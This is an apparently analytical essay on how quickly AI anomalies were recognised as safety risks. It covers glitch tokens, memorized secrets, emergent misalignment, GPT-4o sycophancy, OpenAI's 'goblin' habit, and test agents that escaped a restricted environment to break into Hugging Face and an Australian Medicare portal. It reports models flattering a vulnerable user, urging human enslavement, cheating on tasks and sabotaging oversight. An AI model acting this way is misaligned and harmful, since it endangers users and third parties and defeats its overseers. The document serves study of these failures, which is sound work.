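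*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, May 2024) added a security framing and an automatic way to find glitch tokens. The method first examines the tokenizer, which can reveal tokens that no ordinary text will produce. It then searches the model's weights for tokens whose entries resemble those of tokens known to be unused. Finally, it asks the model to repeat the most suspicious ones, about 2% of the vocabulary, and counts those it almost never reproduces. Typically 5% to 50% of the tested tokens failed, depending on the model, or 0.1% to 1% of the whole vocabulary.

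Land and Bartolo gave several reasons to remove glitch tokens. Unused tokens waste space in the vocabulary, and they can trigger unwanted output, which matters more when AI agents process text from outside sources. They might also make it easier to get around a model's safeguards, since they push the model outside the range of inputs it was trained on. Land and Bartolo recommended that developers prepare text the same way for the tokenizer and the model, and check for undertrained tokens after small test runs.

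The security argument is sound as far as it goes, but a developer can test every token in a model's vocabulary, whereas nobody could list every adversarial image, because an attacker can alter any photograph. Rumbelow and Watkins tested all of GPT-3's tokens within weeks. A developer who finds bad tokens can remove them, train the model on them or block them at the input. This would not protect the model from odd combinations of ordinary tokens, which automated searches had been finding since 2019. An attacker who can already use those combinations gains little from a glitch token, unless it works better or is harder to detect.

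### The lag from each starting point

Three framings and three possible starting points give nine lags.

| Clock starts | Until the reliability framing, April 2024 | Until the security framing, May 2024 | Until the alignment framing, about the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, GPT-2's vocabulary becomes public | about 5 years | about 5 years | nearly 6 years |
| December 2021, notes on GPT-2's embeddings | about 28 months | about 29 months | about 3 years |
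| 5 February 2023, LessWrong post | about 14 months | about 15 months | about 22 months |

The first row measures how long the tokens went unnoticed, so it isn't a recognition lag. The second fits the definition best, since an anomaly can be an unexpected internal structure and the researcher at Redwood described one in detail. The third row applies if the anomaly is instead the behaviour, meaning the failed repetitions and the insults. The alignment lag is the least certain. It is close to zero if the fingerprinting proposal counts, but that proposal treated the tokens as evidence about models, not as a hazard.

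### Repairs and recurrences

OpenAI apparently acted fast. By 14 February 2023, nine days after the LessWrong post, Rumbelow and Watkins reported that ChatGPT seemed to have been patched, although the older GPT-3 model still behaved very strangely. The fix did not reach every model OpenAI released. In June, Willison (2023) noted in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string probably came from davidjl123, who had posted 163,477 times on r/counting.

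Google's Gemma team also made a fix after Land and Bartolo reported their findings. Neither fix shows that the company saw a safety problem, because a developer would also want to fix a chatbot that only gets usernames wrong.

Glitch tokens continued to appear after *Fishing for Magikarp* published a detection method. Eight months later, in January 2025, *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) drew attention to an exploration of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The exploration used much the same test as in 2023, asking the models to repeat each token and nothing else. The models took " Nameeee" variously for an emoji and a mathematical expression. A developer could have run that test before release. Such a failure would be a minor bug in a chatbot, but it would matter more in an agent that has to copy a file or account name exactly before acting on it.

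## Why were some oddities recognized as dangerous at once?

After Rumbelow and Watkins published their post on glitch tokens, more than a year passed before anyone clearly argued that the tokens could hurt somebody. For two other language model anomalies, the researchers who reported them explained the danger in the same paper. In 2018 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that models memorize secrets from their training text and presented this as a privacy risk. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment.

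### Secrets in the training text

A program that completes people's sentences might reveal someone else's private information. To test this, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a network on the result. The network had about 600,000 parameters, too few to memorize the whole text. When they gave it the sentence up to "078-", it supplied the remaining digits.

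They called this unintended memorization, meaning that a network retains data that is irrelevant to its task and does not improve its accuracy. It began early in training and persisted throughout, so it was not a sign of training for too long. Stopping early and randomly switching off neurons during training, two common remedies for overtraining, did not prevent it. Only differentially private training, which limits the influence of each example and adds noise, eliminated it completely, and the resulting models were somewhat worse.

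To measure the effect, the team planted random sequences called canaries in the training text. It then checked how probable the trained model considered each canary, compared with all the others that the team could have planted. The exposure of a canary is

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

where the rank is the canary's position when the candidates are sorted from most to least probable. Suppose the secret is a four-digit PIN. There are 10,000 candidates, and log₂ 10,000 is about 13.3.

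| Rank of the true PIN | Exposure | Guesses needed, taking candidates in the model's order |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 13.3 − 12.3 = 1.0 | 5,000, no better than guessing at random |
| 10 | 13.3 − 3.3 = 10.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 13.3 − 0 = 13.3 | 1 |

Each additional point of exposure halves the number of guesses needed. In one of the team's experiments, the canary was a nine-digit number, so there were a billion candidates and the highest possible exposure was about 30. The canary ranked first, and the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit, was about 15 times less probable under the model.

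Carlini and colleagues also applied the test to Smart Compose, a Google product that suggests how to finish an email and was trained on the messages of millions of users. Even a canary planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, which made it roughly a thousand times more probable than a random phrase but still far too improbable for the team's methods to extract. The team used the results to limit how much the model could learn from rare sequences. A company was therefore already acting on the warning when the paper appeared, which is unsurprising, since some of the researchers worked at Google.

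The warning covered two of the three framings. The team explicitly described a security problem, in which curious or malevolent users send a model many queries to extract secrets. It also noted that a user might come across a secret by accident, which is a reliability problem.

The lag for memorized text is close to zero. It would be about 15 months if counted from November 2016, when Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that image classifiers could memorize randomly assigned labels, and treated this as a puzzle about why networks work on new data at all. But a memorized random label reveals no private information, and Reza Shokri and colleagues had already shown, as a privacy problem, that an outsider could often tell whether a particular record had been in a model's training data.

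Demonstrating the danger in well-known models took longer. In December 2020 Carlini and another team, which included OpenAI researchers, reported recovering more than 600 passages of training text from GPT-2, including one person's name, email address and phone number. On 28 November 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported recovering more than 10,000 distinct passages from ChatGPT for about $200 in fees. They had told OpenAI 90 days earlier, on 30 August. These results came 34 and 69 months after the first warning, but they confirmed a risk that security researchers had already recognized.

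### How insecure code led to praise for tyrants

Emergent misalignment was discovered by accident. Owain Evans, who leads the safety nonprofit Truthful AI and supervised the work, described the discovery to Filan (2025) on the podcast AXRP. His group had been studying whether models could describe habits they had picked up through fine-tuning, a short round of additional training on a narrow set of examples. One model had learned to write code with security holes. When the researchers asked about its limitations, it answered that its code sometimes had vulnerabilities. They also asked it to score its own alignment from 0 to 100, and it gave much lower scores than the original model did.

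Betley wondered whether the model was really misaligned, since writing bad code is far from what people usually mean by the word. He asked it open-ended questions, such as which historical figures it would invite to dinner, and it sometimes named leading Nazis. Evans was sceptical at first, because heavy fine-tuning on one narrow task can break a model, and these might have been random answers that happened to look evil.

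The team therefore ran a controlled experiment, described in the journal version of the work, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the vulnerability. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in response to new requests more than 80% of the time. The team then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, many times each. A second copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for coherence and for alignment with human values, and the team discarded the incoherent answers.

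The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that had tended to bring them out, and 6% of the time on a broader set that the team had fixed in advance. The original model gave none on the eight questions. The fine-tuned model claimed that AIs should enslave humans, suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs, and advised someone who was tired of their husband to consider a hitman.

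Three other models helped to isolate the cause:

| Fine-tuning data | What it tested | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code, for almost the same requests | whether any narrow coding task has this effect | 1–2% at most, by Evans's estimate |
| Compliance with harmful requests | whether the model had only lost its habit of refusing | very few |
| The same insecure code, but requested by the user, for example for a class | whether the code itself has this effect | no similar pattern |

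The last row is the most informative, because the code was identical. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent implied by the examples made the difference. In Evans's explanation, fine-tuning makes the model more likely to do something an aligned assistant would rarely do, and one way to do this is to make the assistant's whole character more malicious. Once the model writes insecure code almost every time, the data has little further effect, which would explain why training on the same examples for longer did not make the other answers much worse.

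The first version of the paper already had the alignment framing in its title, *Emergent Misalignment*, so the lag is zero if counted from that paper. Filan recalled that the group had speculated, in a footnote to its previous paper, that models trained on insecure code might be more likely to lie. Evans could not say whether the group wrote this before or after noticing the broader problem. Even if the footnote counts as the first observation, the lag is only about five weeks, and the footnote was already about dishonesty.

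### Had anyone predicted it?

Many people said afterwards that they had expected narrow training to cause broad misalignment. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the result, quotes a reader who thought it fairly straightforward that a model trained to work against people in one area would do so in others. Evans replied that researchers his team had surveyed before publication, without telling them the result, had not expected it. He later told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the survey was small and that he knew of no theory that would have predicted the effect. His team also wrote in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that, as far as it knew, nobody had predicted such behaviour.

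The survey is not strong evidence, because it was small and run by people with an interest in the result being surprising. But it is better evidence than recollections from after the announcement, because the respondents answered before they could have known the result.

The journal's referees also disagreed. One found the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans very surprising. Another thought it followed from earlier work by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests. On that view, fine-tuning had only removed the model's restraint. In the published exchange with the referees on *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley answered that refusals protect against users with bad intentions, whereas his models gave harmful answers to harmless questions. The second row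 of the table supports him, because models that had only stopped refusing behaved quite differently from his.

Even if the referee were right, the lag would be short. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in October 2023 that even innocent-looking fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals, and they described this as a safety problem from the start.

### Follow-ups and challenges, 2025 to 2026

Other groups took up the finding within weeks. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, published in April, Evans (2025) reported that the effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1 and also appeared in models that had not been trained on people's preferences. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about half the time, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini gave almost none.

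In June a team at OpenAI proposed an internal cause. Using sparse autoencoders, it found features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. The team called the most important one a "toxic persona", and several others related to sarcasm and satire. Strengthening the features made a model more misaligned and weakening them made it less so, which is good evidence that they help cause the behaviour, though describing a feature as a persona is an interpretation.

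OpenAI also found that broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure, but 25% was enough with bad medical advice. Further training on a small number of harmless examples, even from a different field, reversed much of the misalignment. Fine-tuning a model to cheat on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight, but did not produce broad misalignment.

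In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, also from June 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned open models with half a billion to 32 billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions for extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned. In a third study that month, James Chua and colleagues found misalignment rates of 40% to 51% in GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning it on medical, legal and security data and on insecure code.

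Critics mostly questioned the size of the effect. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* objected that the most striking figures came from hand-picked questions, or from asking the model to answer in a code format that resembled its training data. They thought the cleanest result for an open model was barely notable. Betley's team had found that misalignment increased when the questions looked more like the training examples. Another group's paper, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, proposed different instructions for the model that scores the answers, and compared the two versions on the 48 questions Betley's team had fixed in advance. The referee who doubted the novelty also doubted the practical importance, arguing that few companies would train a product on insecure code.

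These criticisms cast more doubt on the headline rate of 20% than on the effect itself, which several groups had by then found with other data and other models. Betley conceded that developers who choose their data carefully are unlikely to cause the effect. He worried more about deliberate tampering with training data, and about companies that train one model on another's output without checking it closely.

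*Nature* received the article in April 2025 and published it in January 2026, eleven months after the first version. The referee who favoured publication saw a striking resemblance to an incident in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and thought emergent misalignment might have occurred in a released product. This was speculation, since similar symptoms can have different causes.

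### What made recognition so fast?

Memorization and emergent misalignment shared four features that could explain why they were recognized quickly. The danger already had a name, the researchers already worked on dangers of that sort, anyone who read the output could see the harm, and the papers supplied a measure that others could reuse. Because both cases had all four, comparing them cannot show which ones mattered. The order of events within each case is more informative, and so are the slower cases, which lacked some of these features.

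The best support for the hypothesis that a prior concept shortens the lag is how the discoveries happened. Carlini (2019) began a plain-language account of *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks* by asking how new technologies affect people's privacy. His team had planted a secret to see whether a model would reveal it, so they were worried about privacy before they observed the problem. Nobody looked for broad misalignment in this way, but Evans's group asked a model to rate its own alignment, which the researchers would hardly have done without already having the concept. In both cases the concept helped researchers find the anomaly as well as interpret it.

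Researchers could recognize an oddity as dangerous at once without having predicted it, if they already had a concept for the danger. They had long worried about misaligned AI, but those surveyed did not expect training on insecure code to cause it. Evaluation awareness had been predicted in writing, yet it took about a year after Claude's remark about pizza toppings for someone to connect the remark to the prediction.

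Having the relevant concept is also not enough for people to recognize a danger at once. In 2019, Olah already hoped to catch dangerous models by looking inside them, but the argument that polysemantic neurons stood in the way was not published until almost three years later. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, also had a name well before it caused trouble in a released product.

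It is harder to say whether it mattered that the discoverers were safety or security researchers. Carlini's team and Evans's team were, and so were the spam researchers who recognized evasion immediately. But Rumbelow and Watkins were in an alignment training programme when they found glitch tokens, and no quick safety argument followed. People who work on a danger also tend to be the ones who know about it, so these cases can't show which of the two led to quick recognition. Separating them would take an anomaly discovered by outsiders who knew about the danger but did not work on it.

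Visible harm probably mattered a lot. Anyone can understand why a program should not reveal a stranger's social security number or recommend a hitman. Carlini and colleagues wrote that actually extracting secrets, such as credit card numbers from a model trained on emails from the energy company Enron, had helped convince practitioners that the problem was serious. This was only their impression, but it is direct testimony about what persuaded people. With emergent misalignment, Betley began to suspect something serious after reading answers to ordinary questions, not after seeing the insecure code.

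When a model recommends hiring a hitman, the anomaly is itself the harm, so anyone who notices the behaviour also notices the danger. The lag in such cases is short almost by definition. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars looks harmless until someone explains why it could be a safety problem. Glitch tokens fall in between. GPT-3 responded to some of them with insults in plain English, but it wasn't clear who would be harmed.

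Reusable measures cannot explain why the discoverers saw the danger, because the measures came afterwards. Carlini's team developed the exposure measure after watching a model complete the planted number, and Betley's team built its test after he saw the dinner invitations. The measures may well have sped up others' response. Betley pointed out that later groups kept using his team's questions, which they could do without agreeing on how to interpret the scores. But glitch tokens had a simple test from the first day, and the security argument still took 15 months.

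## How long does recognition take inside a company that is shipping the model?

Sycophancy, or flattery of users, was a recognized safety concern years before OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update because of it in April 2025. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra warned that rewarding a model for human approval might produce one that pursues only approval. Ethan Perez and colleagues measured sycophancy in real models in 2022, and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied its causes in 2023. As with evaluation awareness, the warning came before anyone documented the behaviour, so the recognition lag is negative.

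A company that sells a model can't act on such a warning until its staff notice the behaviour in their own product, decide that it matters and find a way to stop it. OpenAI has described this process for the 2025 update and for a stranger case, in which its models began to use the word "goblin" unusually often. Most of what outsiders know about either case comes from OpenAI, which chose what to include.

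### What researchers already knew about flattery

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former technology officials of US government agencies, summarizes the earlier research. In a 2023 study, Anthropic researchers collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanoes form mountains, and used them to test preference models, which predict which of two answers people will like better. The models often scored a well-written answer that confirmed the misconception higher than an accurate one that corrected it. Other researchers found that models would agree with false mathematical statements that the user had stated first, and that larger models were more sycophantic.

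OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. It could also have tested for sycophancy, because researchers had published two sets of test questions that any developer could use.

### A reward that favoured agreement

OpenAI explained the failure on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI finishes training a model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In simplified form, the total reward for an answer is

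R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

where r₁ to rₖ are the scores and w₁ to wₖ are the weights that developers give them.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI published neither its scores nor its weights, so the example below uses invented numbers to show how the new signal could change the outcome when a user asks about a bad business plan.

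| Answer | Main score | User feedback score | Total if feedback has 20% of the weight | Total if feedback has 50% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattery | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

A flattering answer gets the higher total score once user feedback carries more than about 43% of the weight, although the individual scores and the definition of a good answer haven't changed. Training then pushes the model towards flattery even if the difference in total score is small.

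In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The changes included fresher data and a different way of using the model's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so in general.

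### Why the update passed its checks

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's ability and behaviour, had experts chat with it, checked its safety, and ran an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small group of users with those of people using the existing version. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. This is the security framing, but sycophancy can occur without an attacker. OpenAI also had tests for deception and made-up facts, but used them mainly to track progress, not to block a launch.

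The A/B test results looked good, but the test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much people used the model. The new reward signal was also based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a test that counts them, so the test was poorly suited to reveal the fault that training had introduced.

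Some of the expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but nobody had asked the testers to look for it, and no release test measured it. The company chose to rely on its favourable metrics over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users soon posted examples. Georgetown Law describes a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation.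 On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

It therefore took three days from the start of the rollout to the first fix, and about five to the end of the rollback. OpenAI announced that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process more than two years after Perez and colleagues published their measurements of sycophancy. OpenAI has not dated the testers' complaints, so outsiders can't calculate how long the company took to act on them.

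Georgetown Law suggests another reason the update got through. OpenAI had dissolved a team working on the alignment of very capable AI in May 2024, and many safety researchers had left. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had sharply cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. These changes may have contributed, but more time for the existing tests would not have helped much, because none of them measured sycophancy. A company with more safety staff might have built such a test earlier, or listened to its testers.

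In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later it promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers test some releases early and to announce even small updates, because it had said little about this one in advance. Georgetown Law found that, as of July 2025, OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

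### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's first statement on sycophancy also promised users a choice of several default personalities. It later offered one called "Nerdy", with a system prompt that instructed the model to be a playful and wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". In *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, OpenAI traced a strange habit to the training of this personality.

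In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was too familiar with them. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include both words in the search. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though "goblin" had been rare before. OpenAI did not find the increase especially alarming and did not look for the cause.

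The habit became much stronger with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Some users said that "goblin" turned up in almost every conversation, as Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported. This time OpenAI checked where the mentions came from. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers and 66.7% of its goblins. The number of mentions per answer was therefore about 78 times as high with that personality as without it:

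(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language but not for goblins, so OpenAI suspected that training was the cause. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with goblins or gremlins higher.

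This explained the goblins in Nerdy answers but not the remaining third. OpenAI therefore followed how often the words appeared during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, even though the model received the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from one setting to the other, and described how training could reinforce it:

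1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a goblin.
3. The model then uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of these answers as fine-tuning examples for the model to imitate.
5. The model learns from these examples to use the word even more readily, and its next answers contain more goblins for developers to reuse.

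The reward is needed to start this loop, but imitation can keep it going. The examples used in step 4 don't have to include the Nerdy prompt, so the habit can spread to ordinary conversations. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also checked mentions of frogs, but most of those were justified.

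In mid-March OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward signal from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins immediately when they tried it in Codex, and the company added an instruction not to mention goblins or various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo, and users who found it in the published code wanted to know why.

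### When did anyone first see a goblin?

OpenAI says it first clearly noticed the habit in November 2025, but that it may have begun earlier. Gizmodo reported in spring 2026 that some users had been noticing it for at least a year. If they were right, the habit is older than the option to choose a personality, which OpenAI was still building in late April 2025. The Nerdy reward would then have amplified an existing habit, and OpenAI's account would explain why the habit grew but not how it began.

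Gizmodo gave no dated example, so November 2025 is still the best traceable start. OpenAI took about four months from then to find the cause and more than five to publish it. The company had all of its models' training data and outputs, and its investigators only needed to search for a word. They could probably have found the cause in November, since OpenAI does not describe using any tool or record in March that it lacked four months earlier. That might have been soon enough to keep the goblins out of GPT-5.5, depending on when its training began, which OpenAI has not said.

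### A harmless tic, or a sign that training is hard to track?

Many users found the goblins funny. One user quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* called the habit hilarious, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joked about training the next model with "extra goblins". Nobody was hurt, and a user who disliked the metaphors could ignore them. On this reading, OpenAI was right not to worry in November. A company that investigated every overused word as urgently as a dangerous fault would have less time for the dangerous faults.

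The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* treated the episode as a sign of a deeper problem in training. OpenAI had rewarded a style in a setting that accounted for one in forty answers, but the effects spread to answers outside that setting and to a later model that didn't have it. OpenAI found out only because people noticed an unusual word. If the same reward had made the model slightly less willing to admit mistakes, there would have been no word to search for, and users might never have complained. OpenAI called the goblins a powerful example of how models can apply what they learn from rewards to unrelated situations, but did not describe them as dangerous.

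There is good evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured goblins, but weaker evidence that the habit spread from there. Two rates that rise together could have a common cause, such as goblins already present in shared training data. Training the same model with and without the reward would test this directly, but OpenAI reported no such experiment. Still, goblins appeared in both GPT-5.5's training data and its answers, which is hard to explain unless something carried the habit over from earlier models.

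The goblins are therefore better evidence about oversight than about unintended aims. Emergent misalignment had already shown that narrow training can have broad effects, in experiments designed to study them. The goblins appeared in a commercial product whose developers were not looking for such effects, and persisted after the developers had measured the symptom.

OpenAI dealt with sycophancy faster because users could see the harm and because it still had the previous version of the model, without the fault. Withdrawing the Nerdy personality was just as easy, but that could not remove a habit the next model had already learned. When a company trains overlapping generations of models, a fault that takes a few extra months to understand can end up in another release.

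### Intrusions that took weeks to notice

In 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, broke into other organizations' systems during internal training and testing. Anyone who knew of these intrusions would have seen the danger, so the delays were mainly in detection (the time from an event to its discovery) and disclosure (the time from its discovery to the day the company told those affected or the public).

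The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's main systems to 11–13 July. The other intrusion was into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the intrusion's dates from papers tabled in the Australian parliament.

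| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian time) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 9–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI discovers it | 19–20 July | by 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the organization | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learns of an intrusion | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility | 21 July | 24 September |

Three days before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious in its own systems, Hugging Face told the public that someone had attacked it. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day, and told the public the next day. It might have known sooner. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that a team at OpenAI had noticed by 26 May that models under test were reaching the open internet from an environment meant to keep them off it. OpenAI raised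 the alarm nearly eight weeks later, in July, after an alert about a separate intrusion into its own research systems.

OpenAI conceded in August that some of these early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". The word "could" is fair, because warning signs are easier to pick out afterwards, and OpenAI has not said how many similar reports led to no larger problem. But this part of the delay arose because people at the company saw the behaviour and did not treat it as the beginning of something worse, much as happened with the testers who found GPT-4o slightly off.

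The Medicare intrusion took longer to find and report at every stage. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted a review of billions of past agent runs, and by then the intrusion was nearly eight weeks old. OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an address meant for security tips from the public, and agency staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

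Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the reasons at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He testified that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said that staff had seen the matter as technical and looked for technical people to contact, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The first reason would be sensible for a puzzling verbal habit, where an early announcement might be wrong, but it is much weaker for an intrusion, because the victim needs to secure its systems before anyone has a full explanation.

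The agency had not noticed either. Kwon agreed that the Medicare intrusion might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. Jose and Thomas (2026) reported in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the late notice and said the government would also investigate why its own systems had missed the breach.

The detection lag was long partly because OpenAI was recording far more than people could read. Information Age reported that the company was using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, which cost more than US$500,000 a day. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, and by the time of the hearing OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide. If the search finds older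 intrusions, their detection lags will be longer than any in the table.

OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and raises an alarm if one uses the internet in a way it should not. Kwon credited this monitoring with a much shorter delay in a new case, in which the company told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. This is a single case, and the 48-hour figure comes from OpenAI. Such an alarm also depends on developers knowing in advance what a model must not do. They could specify this for an intrusion but had not thought to do so for goblins.

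## How do the lags compare, and can they be trusted?

Researchers took much longer to recognize polysemantic neurons as a safety problem than any of the other anomalies, and this holds for any defensible choice of dates. Most other rankings depend on the dates chosen. The list of cases is short and leaves out every anomaly that nobody has yet called dangerous, so it is a poor guide to whether recognition is speeding up.

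### The dates side by side

The numbers in brackets are the shortest and longest defensible lags, in months. A negative number means the warning came before the observation. The row for adversarial images starts from the deep-learning discovery because computer security researchers had no lag.

| Anomaly | First observation | First publication | Security or reliability framing | Alignment framing | First fix or check |
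|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images | December 2013 | December 2013 | December 2014 to November 2015 (12 to 23) | June 2016 (30) | December 2013, adversarial training |
| Polysemantic neurons | December 2013 to November 2017 | same dates | September 2022, tentative (58 to 105) | September 2022 (58 to 105) | October 2023, partial |
| Memorized secrets | November 2016 to early 2018 | early 2018 | early 2018 (0 to 15) | none | early 2018, differentially private training |
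| Glitch tokens | December 2021 to February 2023 | 2022 to February 2023 | April 2024 (14 to 28) | February 2023 to end of 2024 (0 to 36) | February 2023, ChatGPT patched |
| Sycophancy | 2022 | 2022 | by May 2025 (up to about 36) | 2021 (about −12) | 2022, test questions; 2025, release check |
| Evaluation awareness | March 2024 | March 2024 | none clear | July 2014 to March 2025 (−116 to 12) | 2024, test dataset |
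| Emergent misalignment | January to February 2025 | February 2025 | by January 2026 (up to 12) | February 2025 (0 to 1) | June 2025, retraining |
| Goblins | November 2025 | April 2026 | none settled | none settled | March 2026 |

Under the alignment framing, polysemantic neurons had the longest lag, at least 58 months, compared with at most 36 months for any other anomaly. Emergent misalignment took about a month at most. Adversarial images and glitch tokens can't be ranked against each other, because the lag for adversarial images is 30 months and the lag for glitch tokens could be anywhere from 0 to 36. The range for evaluation awareness spans more than ten years, depending on whether a warning about a hypothetical machine counts as recognition.

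The last column shows that for adversarial images and glitch tokens, somebody had a fix before anybody in the same community made a clear safety argument. Szegedy's team reported a partial fix in the same paper that announced the problem. They trained a small digit classifier on a pool of adversarial images that they kept renewing, and its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size with ordinary weight decay and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. They were trying to improve accuracy, and OpenAI may have patched ChatGPT only to stop it looking foolish, so a fix is poor evidence that anyone has recognized a danger. With sycophancy the order was reversed, and the warning and the test questions existed for years before OpenAI checked its releases.

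### Two anomalies in one paper

The 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues allows a nearly controlled comparison. Its abstract reported both adversarial images and doubts about interpreting neurons one at a time, so the two findings had the same authors, date and first readers. Alignment researchers took 30 months to present adversarial images as a safety problem, and 105 months to do so for the difficulty of interpreting single neurons. Chris Olah co-authored both papers that made these arguments.

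This means the gap can't be due to the authors' reputation, the venue, the year, or how many people had heard of the paper. It also wasn't because the right person missed one of the two topics, since Olah worked on both.

But Szegedy and colleagues gave more weight to the failure on altered images than to their evidence about neurons. They called the failure their "main result" and measured it by testing the images designed to fool each of six networks on the other five and counting the errors. Others could try to beat those error rates, but the evidence about neurons, which the team had judged by eye, gave them little to build on.

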